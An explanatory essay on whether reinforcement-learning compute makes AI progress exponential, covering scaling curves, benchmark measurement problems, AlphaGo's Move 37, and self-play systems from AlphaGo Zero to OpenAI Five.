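# Reinforcement-learning compute and the pace of AI progress, from Move 37 to 2026

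## The claim and the three curves behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved unusually fast since 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts first took for a mistake. According to a popular account, this progress is exponential and is driven by the growing amount of computing that developers use for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Julian Schrittwieser, who had worked on AlphaGo's successors, argued in a 2025 essay that progress is exponential. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the research firm SemiAnalysis points to the role of reinforcement learning at OpenAI, which built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model. It credits 18 months of gains in those models to the later stages of training and to more computing for reinforcement learning.

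People who argue about this account often have different graphs in mind. One shows how much compute goes into reinforcement learning each year. Another shows how a model's performance changes with the amount of that compute, and has no dates on it. The third, which is the one most people have seen, shows capability over time. An exponential on one graph can produce a straight line on another, so two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether progress is exponential.

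### Reward and compute

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring actions more likely. The score, called the reward, can be as simple as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. In games, a system can learn through self-play, a form of RL in which it plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does.

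A language model already knows a great deal when RL begins, because it has been pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing. According to *How far can reasoning models scale?*, by the research group Epoch AI, a reasoning model (one that writes out long reasoning before it answers) then goes through an RL stage, in which it attempts difficult problems and receives feedback on its solutions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran such a stage on a mid-sized open model. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, and the algorithm then shifted it towards the kinds of answer that had earned reward. Over 200 steps, the model wrote more than 1.6 million answers.

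All this takes arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, and RL compute is the part used for RL, including writing all those attempts. Epoch AI estimates that RL for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fifth of the number used to pretrain its base model.

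Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses each time it answers, searches or reasons. More of it can improve the result, as *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes. The same model, with no further training, may solve more problems when it can reason for longer. A published score therefore reflects both the model's training and how much inference compute the testers allowed.

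### Three curves

The curve of RL compute over time measures an input. Developers decide how many chips to run and for how long, so RL compute can grow exponentially in the strict sense, multiplying by the same factor in every equal period. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier, and Epoch AI thinks this figure almost certainly refers to the RL stage. Total training compute has grown more slowly. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts its growth for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020.

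Growth of this kind has a constant doubling time. A quantity that multiplies by *g* each year doubles every 12 × log 2 / log *g* months, or every 5.2 months at 5× a year. Ten doublings make roughly a thousandfold increase, a rule of thumb that Kucharski recommends in *Exponentially counterintuitive*. At 5× a year, ten doublings take a little over four years.

The RL scaling curve shows how a model's performance changes with RL compute. To draw it, researchers test a model at several points during RL training and plot its scores against the compute used so far. They usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where 1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100. Scores plotted this way often fall near a straight line, a pattern called log-linear. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's published curves for o1 and o3 were roughly log-linear, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports sustained log-linear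 gains from the company's own RL recipe.

A log-linear curve shows steeply diminishing returns, although it looks steady. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, then starting from one unit of compute, the first 10 points require 9 more units, the next 10 require 90, and the 10 after that require 900.

The public debate is mostly about the curve of capability over time. Each model is a dot, with its release date on the horizontal axis and some measure of ability on the vertical. RL compute is only one of the things that affect a model's ability. Others include better pretraining, better algorithms, better data and more inference compute. If the plot has a logarithmic axis, it is usually the vertical one, and a straight line then means exponential growth. A reader who interprets an RL scaling curve the same way will mistake diminishing returns for exponential growth, because its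 logarithmic axis is the horizontal one.

### How the curves combine

Take the example of 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and let compute grow tenfold a year. The score then rises by 10 points a year. If compute grows fourfold a year instead, each year covers only about 0.6 of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.60), and the score rises by about 6 points. In general, if each tenfold increase adds *k* points and compute multiplies by *g* each year, the score after *t* years is

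S(t) = S₀ + k · log₁₀(g) · t

which is a straight line in time. The exponential in the input and the logarithm in the returns cancel.

| Growth in compute | Doubling time | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 12 months | 3 |
| 4× a year | 6 months | 6 |
| 5× a year | 5.2 months | 7 |
| 10× a year | 3.6 months | 10 |
| 10× every four months | 1.2 months | 30 |

The line stays straight only while compute keeps growing exponentially. If a developer instead adds the same amount of compute every year, going from one unit to two, three and then four, the yearly gains shrink from 3.0 points to 1.8 and then 1.2.

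The bottom row of the table shows the pace at which RL compute grew from o1 to o3. That pace cannot last long, because RL compute is part of training compute and cannot exceed it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that RL compute growing 10× every few months would reach the scale of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI put at about 4× a year. In the example, progress would then fall from 30 points a year to 6.

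In that case, the RL scaling curve would be unchanged, and a tenfold increase would still add 10 points. But someone who watched only capability over time would see a sharp slowdown and might well conclude that RL had stopped working. They could just as easily conclude that the methods had improved when a burst of spending alone had bent the capability curve upwards.

### Where the straight line bends

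A percentage score cannot pass 100, so a log-linear curve has to bend somewhere. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fit RL runs with an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. Their formula for the score R after an amount of compute C is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the climb is.

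A hypothetical model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1, would score about 24% at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, about 56% at ten times C_mid, and just under 60% at a hundred times C_mid. The tenfold increases in compute just before and after C_mid each add about 16 points, and the next adds about 3.

An S-curve is almost straight near its middle, so it is hard to tell from a log-linear curve while a run is still going. Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the same two training runs, and the two were often nearly indistinguishable over the range of compute used for fitting. They then continued training to almost double that compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, and the log-linear curve increasingly overpredicted its scores.

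If compute grows exponentially, the S-curve formula gives an S-curve in time. Early on, the gain multiplies by a constant factor each year, which is exponential growth. The curve is close to linear in the middle and flat at the end. An observer could correctly report all three patterns in turn, even though the process followed the same formula throughout.

The same ambiguity appears in real data on capability over time. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The midpoint of the fitted curve was already in the past. These data are usually read as exponential, and Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone cannot rule out either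 shape.

### Choosing the vertical axis

Even with perfect data, it would be hard to decide what to put on the vertical axis. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for general capability that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. According to Epoch AI, the best models' ECI has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Time horizons, however, appear to have grown exponentially over much the same years.

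The ECI and the time horizon largely track the same progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio held, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase. Starting from a model with an ECI of 130 and a time horizon of one hour, the next three years would bring models with ECIs of 144, 158 and 172 and time horizons of about 7, 48 and 340 hours. Because the time horizon would multiply by a constant factor each year while the ECI rose by a constant amount, both would form straight lines if the hours were plotted on a logarithmic axis.

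Neither picture is the true one, because capability has no natural unit. Unlike a metre, a percentage point on a benchmark has no fixed size, since it counts tasks the designers chose. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 points means that a model has solved 60 more of them. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems needed, and the score would be the same either way. Vaintrob accepts such scores for loosely ranking models but distrusts conclusions drawn from the slope of a line or a bend in it.

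The trouble gets worse near the top of a test. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model to convert scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier into ECI. At a score of 50%, the estimate of a model's ECI is accurate to within about 0.75 points. At 95%, the margin is 4 points, because models of quite different ability score close to the maximum.

An index pools many benchmarks largely to get around the ceiling of any single one, but pooling does not produce a natural unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, has to assume that scores are roughly proportional to capability, except where a benchmark is too easy or too hard. Epoch AI fits logistic curves, a standard form of S-curve. On a logistic curve running from 0 to 100%, the step from 50% to 73% covers the same distance in capability as the step from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve would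 space the same models differently.

Epoch AI also set the scale's numbers by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to ECI.

Time horizons are measured in hours, which are real units with a real zero, and Vaintrob is less worried about measures of this sort, which estimate something in the world. But these are hours of human working time. If a model goes from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, the equivalent advance for a model at 100 hours could be reaching 101 hours or reaching 200. On the first view, a steady doubling of the time horizon is exponential growth in capability, and on the second it is steady progress. Measuring time can't settle which view is right, so "capability is growing exponentially" has a definite meaning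 only when the speaker names the measure.

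## 2016: AlphaGo and Move 37

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player in an even game on a full-sized board. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, built it. In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul. Its strength came only partly from reinforcement learning. It also learned from millions of human moves and used a great deal of inference compute during each game.

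In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched through huge numbers of continuations and scored the positions it reached with hand-written rules. Neither the search nor the scoring works well in Go. According to *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's post announcing the program, Go's search space is more than a googol (10¹⁰⁰) times larger than that of chess. Go also has no simple count, like the number of pieces left in chess, that shows who is ahead. In Sequoia Capital's interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, the former AlphaGo engineer explains that professionals judge a position by a gut feeling that comes from years of play. DeepMind had to build a program that could judge positions in a similar way.

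### Learning from people, then from self-play

The team started with a policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability. They trained it on 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an internet Go server, adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the moves those players had chosen. In positions it had not seen, it predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%.

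This first stage was pure imitation. In the second, the network learned through self-play, and the only feedback was who won. The team used a method called policy gradient, which raises the probability of every move the network made in a game it won and lowers the probability of every move it made in a game it lost. In symbols, a move *a* in position *s* changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ ∝ z · ∇ log p(a | s)

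Here z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and p(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the move. The ∇ term is the direction to change the weights to make that move more likely. The method is crude, since it reinforces a blunder in a won game as much as a brilliant move. But good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses, so the errors tend to average out over many games. The new network won 80% of its games against the network trained only to imitate human play.

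The third stage produced a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on the human games, the network in effect memorised who had won each one, because positions from the same game are nearly alike and share one result. DeepMind then generated 30 million new games by self-play and took a single position from each. According to course slides from the University of Toronto, the imitation network played the opening moves, the program made one move at random, and the network trained by RL finished the game. The value network learned to predict the result from the position just after the random move.

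AlphaGo treated the result of a game as a win or a loss, with no credit for the margin. It would therefore choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points, which helps explain why some of its moves looked slack to commentators.

| Stage | Training data | Hardware and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy network | 30 million positions from human games | 50 GPUs, four weeks | Predicted 57% of human moves |
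| RL policy network | Self-play games, scored by who won | 50 GPUs, one day to one week | Beat the imitation network in 80% of games |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | 50 GPUs, one week | Estimated the winner from any position |

The second stage took a day according to the Toronto slides, though some accounts of the project give a week. On these figures, the two stages that relied on self-play took between a fifth and a third of the total training time, or roughly 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the imitation stage. For DeepSeek-R1, nine years later, the corresponding ratio of RL to pretraining was about 0.2. The comparison is rough, because time on GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic in neural networks, is only a stand-in for operations, and the AlphaGo figures may leave out the compute used to play the 30 million games. Still,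 RL compute did not dwarf the rest of AlphaGo's training compute.

### Choosing a move

The policy network alone played at about the level of a 3-dan amateur. In a real game, AlphaGo ran a Monte Carlo tree search before choosing a move, rather than simply playing the network's top-ranked move. The search tries out many continuations and keeps a running score for each. This technique had lifted Go programs out of the weak amateur ranks from around 2007, but they soon began to plateau, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), a blog post by a member of the AlphaGo team. DeepMind's contribution was to guide the search with the two networks.

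Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree of possible continuations. At every step it picks the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through this move. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, N(s) counts the simulations that have reached the position, N(s, a) counts those that tried this move there, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves the policy network rates as likely and shrinks each time the search tries them.

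When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network estimates its value, *v*, and a faster, simpler policy plays the game out to the end to get a result, *z*. The survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) gives the formula for combining them as (1 − λ)v + λz, and DeepMind settled on equal weights. AlphaGo then uses the combined score to update Q for every move along the branch. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

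This search used the imitation network as its policy network. The version improved by RL was a stronger player but made the search weaker. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) says this is probably because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one, which gives a search less to explore. The value network, however, worked better when trained on games played by the RL network. RL therefore improved the finished program mainly through the value network.

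On a single machine, AlphaGo lost one of about 500 games against the best existing programs, and it won more than three-quarters of its games when it gave them a four-stone head start. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 200 million for Deep Blue. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. For the Lee match, DeepMind used 48 of Google's custom AI chips, according to Antonoglou. All of this hardware was for playing, so it counts as inference compute.

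### Move 37

Lee had already lost one game when the second began on 10 March. AlphaGo had black, and Aja Huang of DeepMind placed its stones on the board. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players usually play it against a stone on the third line. Lee's stone was on the fourth, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth, where it seemed to concede too much territory along the side.

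IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) recounts that announcers and many of the Go players in the room took Move 37 for a mistake. Lee, who had been out for a cigarette, looked puzzled when he came back and saw the stone, and he took an unusually long time to reply. Antonoglou, who helped build AlphaGo, told Sequoia Capital that the team first thought the program had made an error. David Silver, the lead researcher, said in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that the move had surprised AlphaGo's makers too. Lee resigned after 211 moves and said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading.

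It is less clear how much the move affected the result. IT Brew says it decided the game, but *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020), which analyses the turn with a later Go program, gives it win rates of about 56% to 58%. Those figures suggest a good move in a close game rather than a decisive one. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) supports the choice of move, reporting that KataGo, another later program, would have played the same move after one exchange of stones.

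### What "one in ten thousand" measures

After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, says the figure came from AlphaGo's calculations. It is the probability that the policy network, which had learned to imitate human players, gave the move.

The 1-in-10,000 figure is the network's estimate and not the result of a survey, though people often repeat it as though one player in 10,000 would have found the move. The network had learned mostly from strong amateurs on an internet server, so its estimate doesn't directly describe what a top professional would do. A probability this small is also hard to check for a position that had probably never come up before. The figure doesn't measure the move's quality either, since most moves that a good policy network rates at 1 in 10,000 are bad.

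AlphaGo could still choose such a move because the policy network's probability only affects how soon and how often the search tries it. If all moves looked equally good so far, the search would spread its simulations roughly in proportion to these probabilities, and a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would get its first try after about 10,000 simulations.

In this example, a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, c is 5, and simulations through the unlikely move average 0.1 better than the rest, which equals five extra wins in every hundred games. From then on, the search tries only that move until the bonus for the neglected moves, which is about 5√N / 10,000, grows to 0.1 when N reaches 40,000. By that point, 30,000 simulations have gone through the unlikely move and 10,000 through all the others combined, so the program plays the unlikely move.

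In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey applies the same reasoning to the real game and concludes that move 37 must have had a very high Q to make up for its low probability. Part of that Q came from the value network, which had learned from the results of self-play games and so could rate a position highly even if human players avoided the move that led there. RL therefore contributed to move 37 by helping AlphaGo judge positions, but such an unlikely move also needed a long search, which used inference compute.

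### Move 78

On 13 March, with the match already lost at 3–0, Lee played an unlikely move of his own in the fourth game. Hassabis reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of that game. At move 78, Lee wedged a white stone into the centre of the board. AlphaGo then estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, but it replied badly. The estimate fell sharply around move 87, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180. Google's figure for the chance of a human playing move 78 is also 1 in 10,000.

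AlphaGo could run tens of thousands of simulations for its own next move, which allowed it to find move 37, but it may have had too few to anticipate Lee's move. Only a fraction of the simulations reach an opponent's reply several moves later. If 500 reach a position, a reply given a probability of 1 in 10,000 will normally go untried. The Go commentator David Ormerod suspected at the time that the search had missed Lee's move in roughly this way. This cannot be the full explanation, because AlphaGo kept misjudging the position after Lee had played the move. According to Antonoglou, its evaluations treated the move as a mistake.

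After the match, the team built a benchmark of such blind spots and tried several repairs. Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that the most effective was scaling up their existing method, with a bigger network and more self-play. This modestly supports the idea that RL improves with scale, although the network's design changed at the same time.

Lee found his move unaided in a timed game, so a low probability from a policy network does not prove that a move required insight beyond human reach. The same caution applies to claims of a "Move 37" in science.

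### What experts had forecast

Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected a computer to need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional. Rémi Coulom, who designed the leading program Crazy Stone, had made a similar prediction in *Wired*. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the Lee match, the researcher Miles Brundage cited much more accurate predictions. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, one year too early. In 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, predicted it would take five years at most.

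Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, so the famous estimate of "another decade" comes from remarks by a few people. Yamashita may also have been lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have changed his forecast if he had redone it a year before AlphaGo's win.

Opinion stayed divided even after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, two veterans of game programming, still expected Lee to win. Lee himself predicted a landslide.

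### Counting the jump in years

The research group AI Impacts measures how far a jump is ahead of trend by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. The rating of the best chess program rose from 1984 to 2018 without any jump worth more than ten years, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* singles out only a 2008 jump worth four years of progress.

Big jumps have occurred in many areas of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends in 21 case studies, including ship size, and reports a substantial jump in 20 of the trends. Ten events produced a large jump that clearly broke with the past on at least one measure. These numbers cannot serve as a base rate because AI Impacts mostly picked cases that looked likely to contain a jump.

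The size of the jump in Go depends heavily on which forecast is used as the trend. AlphaGo arrived about ten years earlier than Coulom had forecast but a year later than Yamashita had, so by Yamashita's trend there was no jump.

The historical record is too poor to settle the matter. The first Go program dates from 1968, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites Fotland's warning that early ratings are unreliable because programs seldom entered human tournaments. Later results are hard to compare. To chart them, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* has to combine several national and online rating systems, and the programs it plots ran on anything from two-core laptops at an event in November 2014 to AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs eleven months later.

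Even a clean trend would show only the size of the jump, not its cause. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage included in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go although it contained very little that was technically new. He takes this as evidence that small technical steps can produce sudden leaps in ability. Both observations also fit the more ordinary explanation that DeepMind spent far more on the problem than anyone before it.

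### Hardware and effort

Brundage argues for that explanation in his essay. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, and its Elo rating ranged from about 2200 on the weakest setup to well over 3000 on the strongest. A player who is *d* Elo points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so an 800-point lead means winning about 99% of the time. Brundage describes the range as the difference between amateur and professional skill, even though only the hardware used for playing had changed. He suggests that human players may occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill, which a program with enough hardware could cross in one leap.

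AlphaGo's lead over rival programs was also smaller than the headlines suggested. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, it was rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while Brundage could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. Facebook's darkfmcts3 used up to 64 GPUs, but only one or two people worked on it, compared with 15 to 20 on AlphaGo at DeepMind.

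AlphaGo's rivals were also improving quickly. Darkfmcts3 had climbed two or three amateur grades in a few months to reach 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly after its makers added neural networks. Brundage concluded that people should be slightly less impressed by how sudden AlphaGo's win was, and should take it as a sign that deep reinforcement learning scales well with more hardware and data.

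He acknowledged that nobody had run AlphaGo and its rivals on equal hardware, so he could not say how much of the lead came from better methods, though he thought some of it probably did. AlphaGo's networks could beat leading search programs without doing any search, which suggests that the methods mattered a good deal. The scaling tests varied the playing hardware but kept the trained networks fixed, so they measured the returns to inference compute but not to additional RL compute.

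Brundage also used these tests to make a forecast. The tests had allowed two seconds of thinking per move, and he extended the trend to about five minutes, or 150 times as long. That gave a rating of around 3500, roughly Lee's level. AlphaGo won, but this is weak evidence for the extrapolation because DeepMind had improved the networks, the search and the chips in the meantime. In DeepMind's tests, the Seoul version won more than half its games against the October version even after giving it a head start of three or four stones. Ratings based on a program's games against other versions of itself can overstate progress, but an improvement of that size could explain the win without longer thinking.

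The essay also left the contribution of human data unmeasured. Brundage wrote that it was too soon to say whether AlphaGo could reach the same strength through self-play alone, and that if it did, people should raise their estimates of how far the methods would scale. DeepMind was already planning this experiment and published the result in 2017 as AlphaGo Zero.

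## 2017–2021: Learning from self-play alone

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, starting from the rules and a network that chose moves at random. According to DeepMind (2017), after three days of self-play it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. After 40 days it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. It played on 4 of Google's AI chips (TPUs), while the version that played Lee had used 48.

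RL compute is also easier to study in AlphaGo Zero and its direct successors. They learned only from self-play, so all of their training compute was RL compute.

### The training loop

AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero uses a single network for both. Given a position, the network produces **p**, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, a prediction of who will win.

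The program begins by playing a game against itself, running a tree search before every move. As in AlphaGo, the network's outputs guide the search, but there are no fast play-outs to the end of the game. Each search runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, **π**, from which the program picks its move. These are usually better than the network's own probabilities because the search looks several moves ahead, where it is often easier to tell who is winning. It also runs fewer simulations on moves that led to bad positions.

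When the game is over, the program labels every position in it with the search's probabilities and the final result, *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce its error on a sample of recent positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the error as

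l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network has predicted the right winner, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those from the search. The third discourages large weights. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which become stronger and so supply better targets.

Suppose the network assigns a move a 5% probability, but the search devotes 40% of its simulations to it. Training then moves the network's probability towards 40%. When a similar position comes up, the search tries that move almost immediately and can use its simulations to look further ahead. This training signal is much more precise than AlphaGo's policy gradient because it provides a separate correction for each position.

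A network and a search that learn from each other could also reinforce each other's mistakes. The final result of each game guards against this, because the rules determine who won, regardless of the network's estimates. As a further safeguard, AlphaGo Zero used a new version of the network to generate self-play games only if it won 55% of its games against the best version so far.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Adrian Colyer's summary of DeepMind's paper, reports that after 3 hours the program grabbed stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive, and by 70 hours it was superhuman. It overtook the Lee version after 36 hours, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*.

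McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, counts 4.9 million games and about eight years of thinking time in AlphaGo Zero's shorter training run, which DeepMind completed in three days by running roughly a thousand searches in parallel. The final version trained for 40 days, had a network twice as deep and played about 30 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts its rating more than 1,500 points above those of the best human players, who would expect to win fewer than one game in 5,000 against it.

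In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh says the result suggests that RL can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise. For a direct comparison in Go, DeepMind trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. This network predicted strong players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

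### Why the opponent is the right strength

A beginner who plays Go only against Lee Sedol loses every game. The result is −1 whatever moves the beginner tries, so it doesn't show which moves were better. A beginner playing against a copy of itself wins about half the time, and saving one group of stones may decide the game.

In information theory, the result of an even game carries one bit of information. If one side wins 99% of the time, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, so a learner needs about 12 such games to get as much information from the results as from one even game. In self-play the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, so the games stay close from the first random moves to superhuman play, and nobody has to design a course of lessons.

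Self-play can also lead a program to cycle through strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock learns to switch to paper, then scissors, then rock again, and each version beats the one before without any overall progress. This was not a serious obstacle in Go and chess, because general skill matters enough in those games, but developers of programs for more complicated games had to plan for it.

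### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero still had some features that suited only Go. For instance, a Go position means the same thing after the board is rotated or reflected, so DeepMind had turned each training position into eight. AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017, dropped this trick because it would not work in chess, where pawns move in one direction. AlphaZero also allowed for draws, replaced the 55% test with continual updates to a single network, and used the same search settings for every game except for the amount of random exploration.

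Silver and colleagues trained separate copies of AlphaZero for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). The copies then played 100-game matches.

| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo, Lee version | 100–0–0 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
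| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 60–0–40 |

The champion programs Stockfish and Elmo used rules of thumb that experts had refined over many years. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. The method was general, but the copy trained on chess could not play Go.

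AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, during which 5,000 TPUs generated games and another 64 trained the network. The self-play alone would have taken a single TPU more than two years. As is typical of this kind of RL, nearly all the compute went to generating attempts rather than learning from them.

The chess match is a less clear comparison of methods because AlphaZero ran on 4 TPUs and Stockfish on 64 CPU threads, and there is no obvious way to equate such different hardware. AlphaZero did examine far fewer positions a second, 80,000 to Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests that AlphaZero's judgement was far better.

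MuZero (2019) went further than AlphaZero by searching without the rules. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero replaced all three uses with a network that learns to predict the consequences of a move. The network produces a list of numbers that only has to be good enough for predicting the reward, the best next move and the eventual result, so it doesn't have to reproduce the next board.

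MuZero used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training in each board game. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a smaller network. Its search also remained effective in Go when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it about 100 times as much search time as in training, although one might have expected small errors to accumulate over the moves it predicted.

Because MuZero could search without a program of the game's rules, DeepMind could also apply it to 57 Atari video games. It beat the previous best system in 42 of them. Its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored zero, while the human tester scored 4,753 points. That game requires a long series of correct moves before the player earns any points, so a system that starts with random moves almost never gets a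 reward to learn from.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Board games are short, and both players can see the whole board. OpenAI chose a harder test, the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in Go. For each decision, it chose from between 8,000 and 80,000 actions.

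*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program trained with a standard policy-gradient method and no tree search. To keep it from cycling through the same strategies, the researchers had the program play its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. Training ran for ten months and took about 6.7 × 10²² operations (770 petaflop/s-days). Epoch AI's estimate for the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 is about nine times as large, though the two figures may not count quite the same things.

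In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that people abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game that professionals play. It could handle only 17 of the 117 characters, and OpenAI removed a few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. The program received the state of the game as a table of numbers instead of reading it from a screen. Winning was too rare a signal to learn from on its own, so the team used its own knowledge of the game to add rewards for things like collecting resources.

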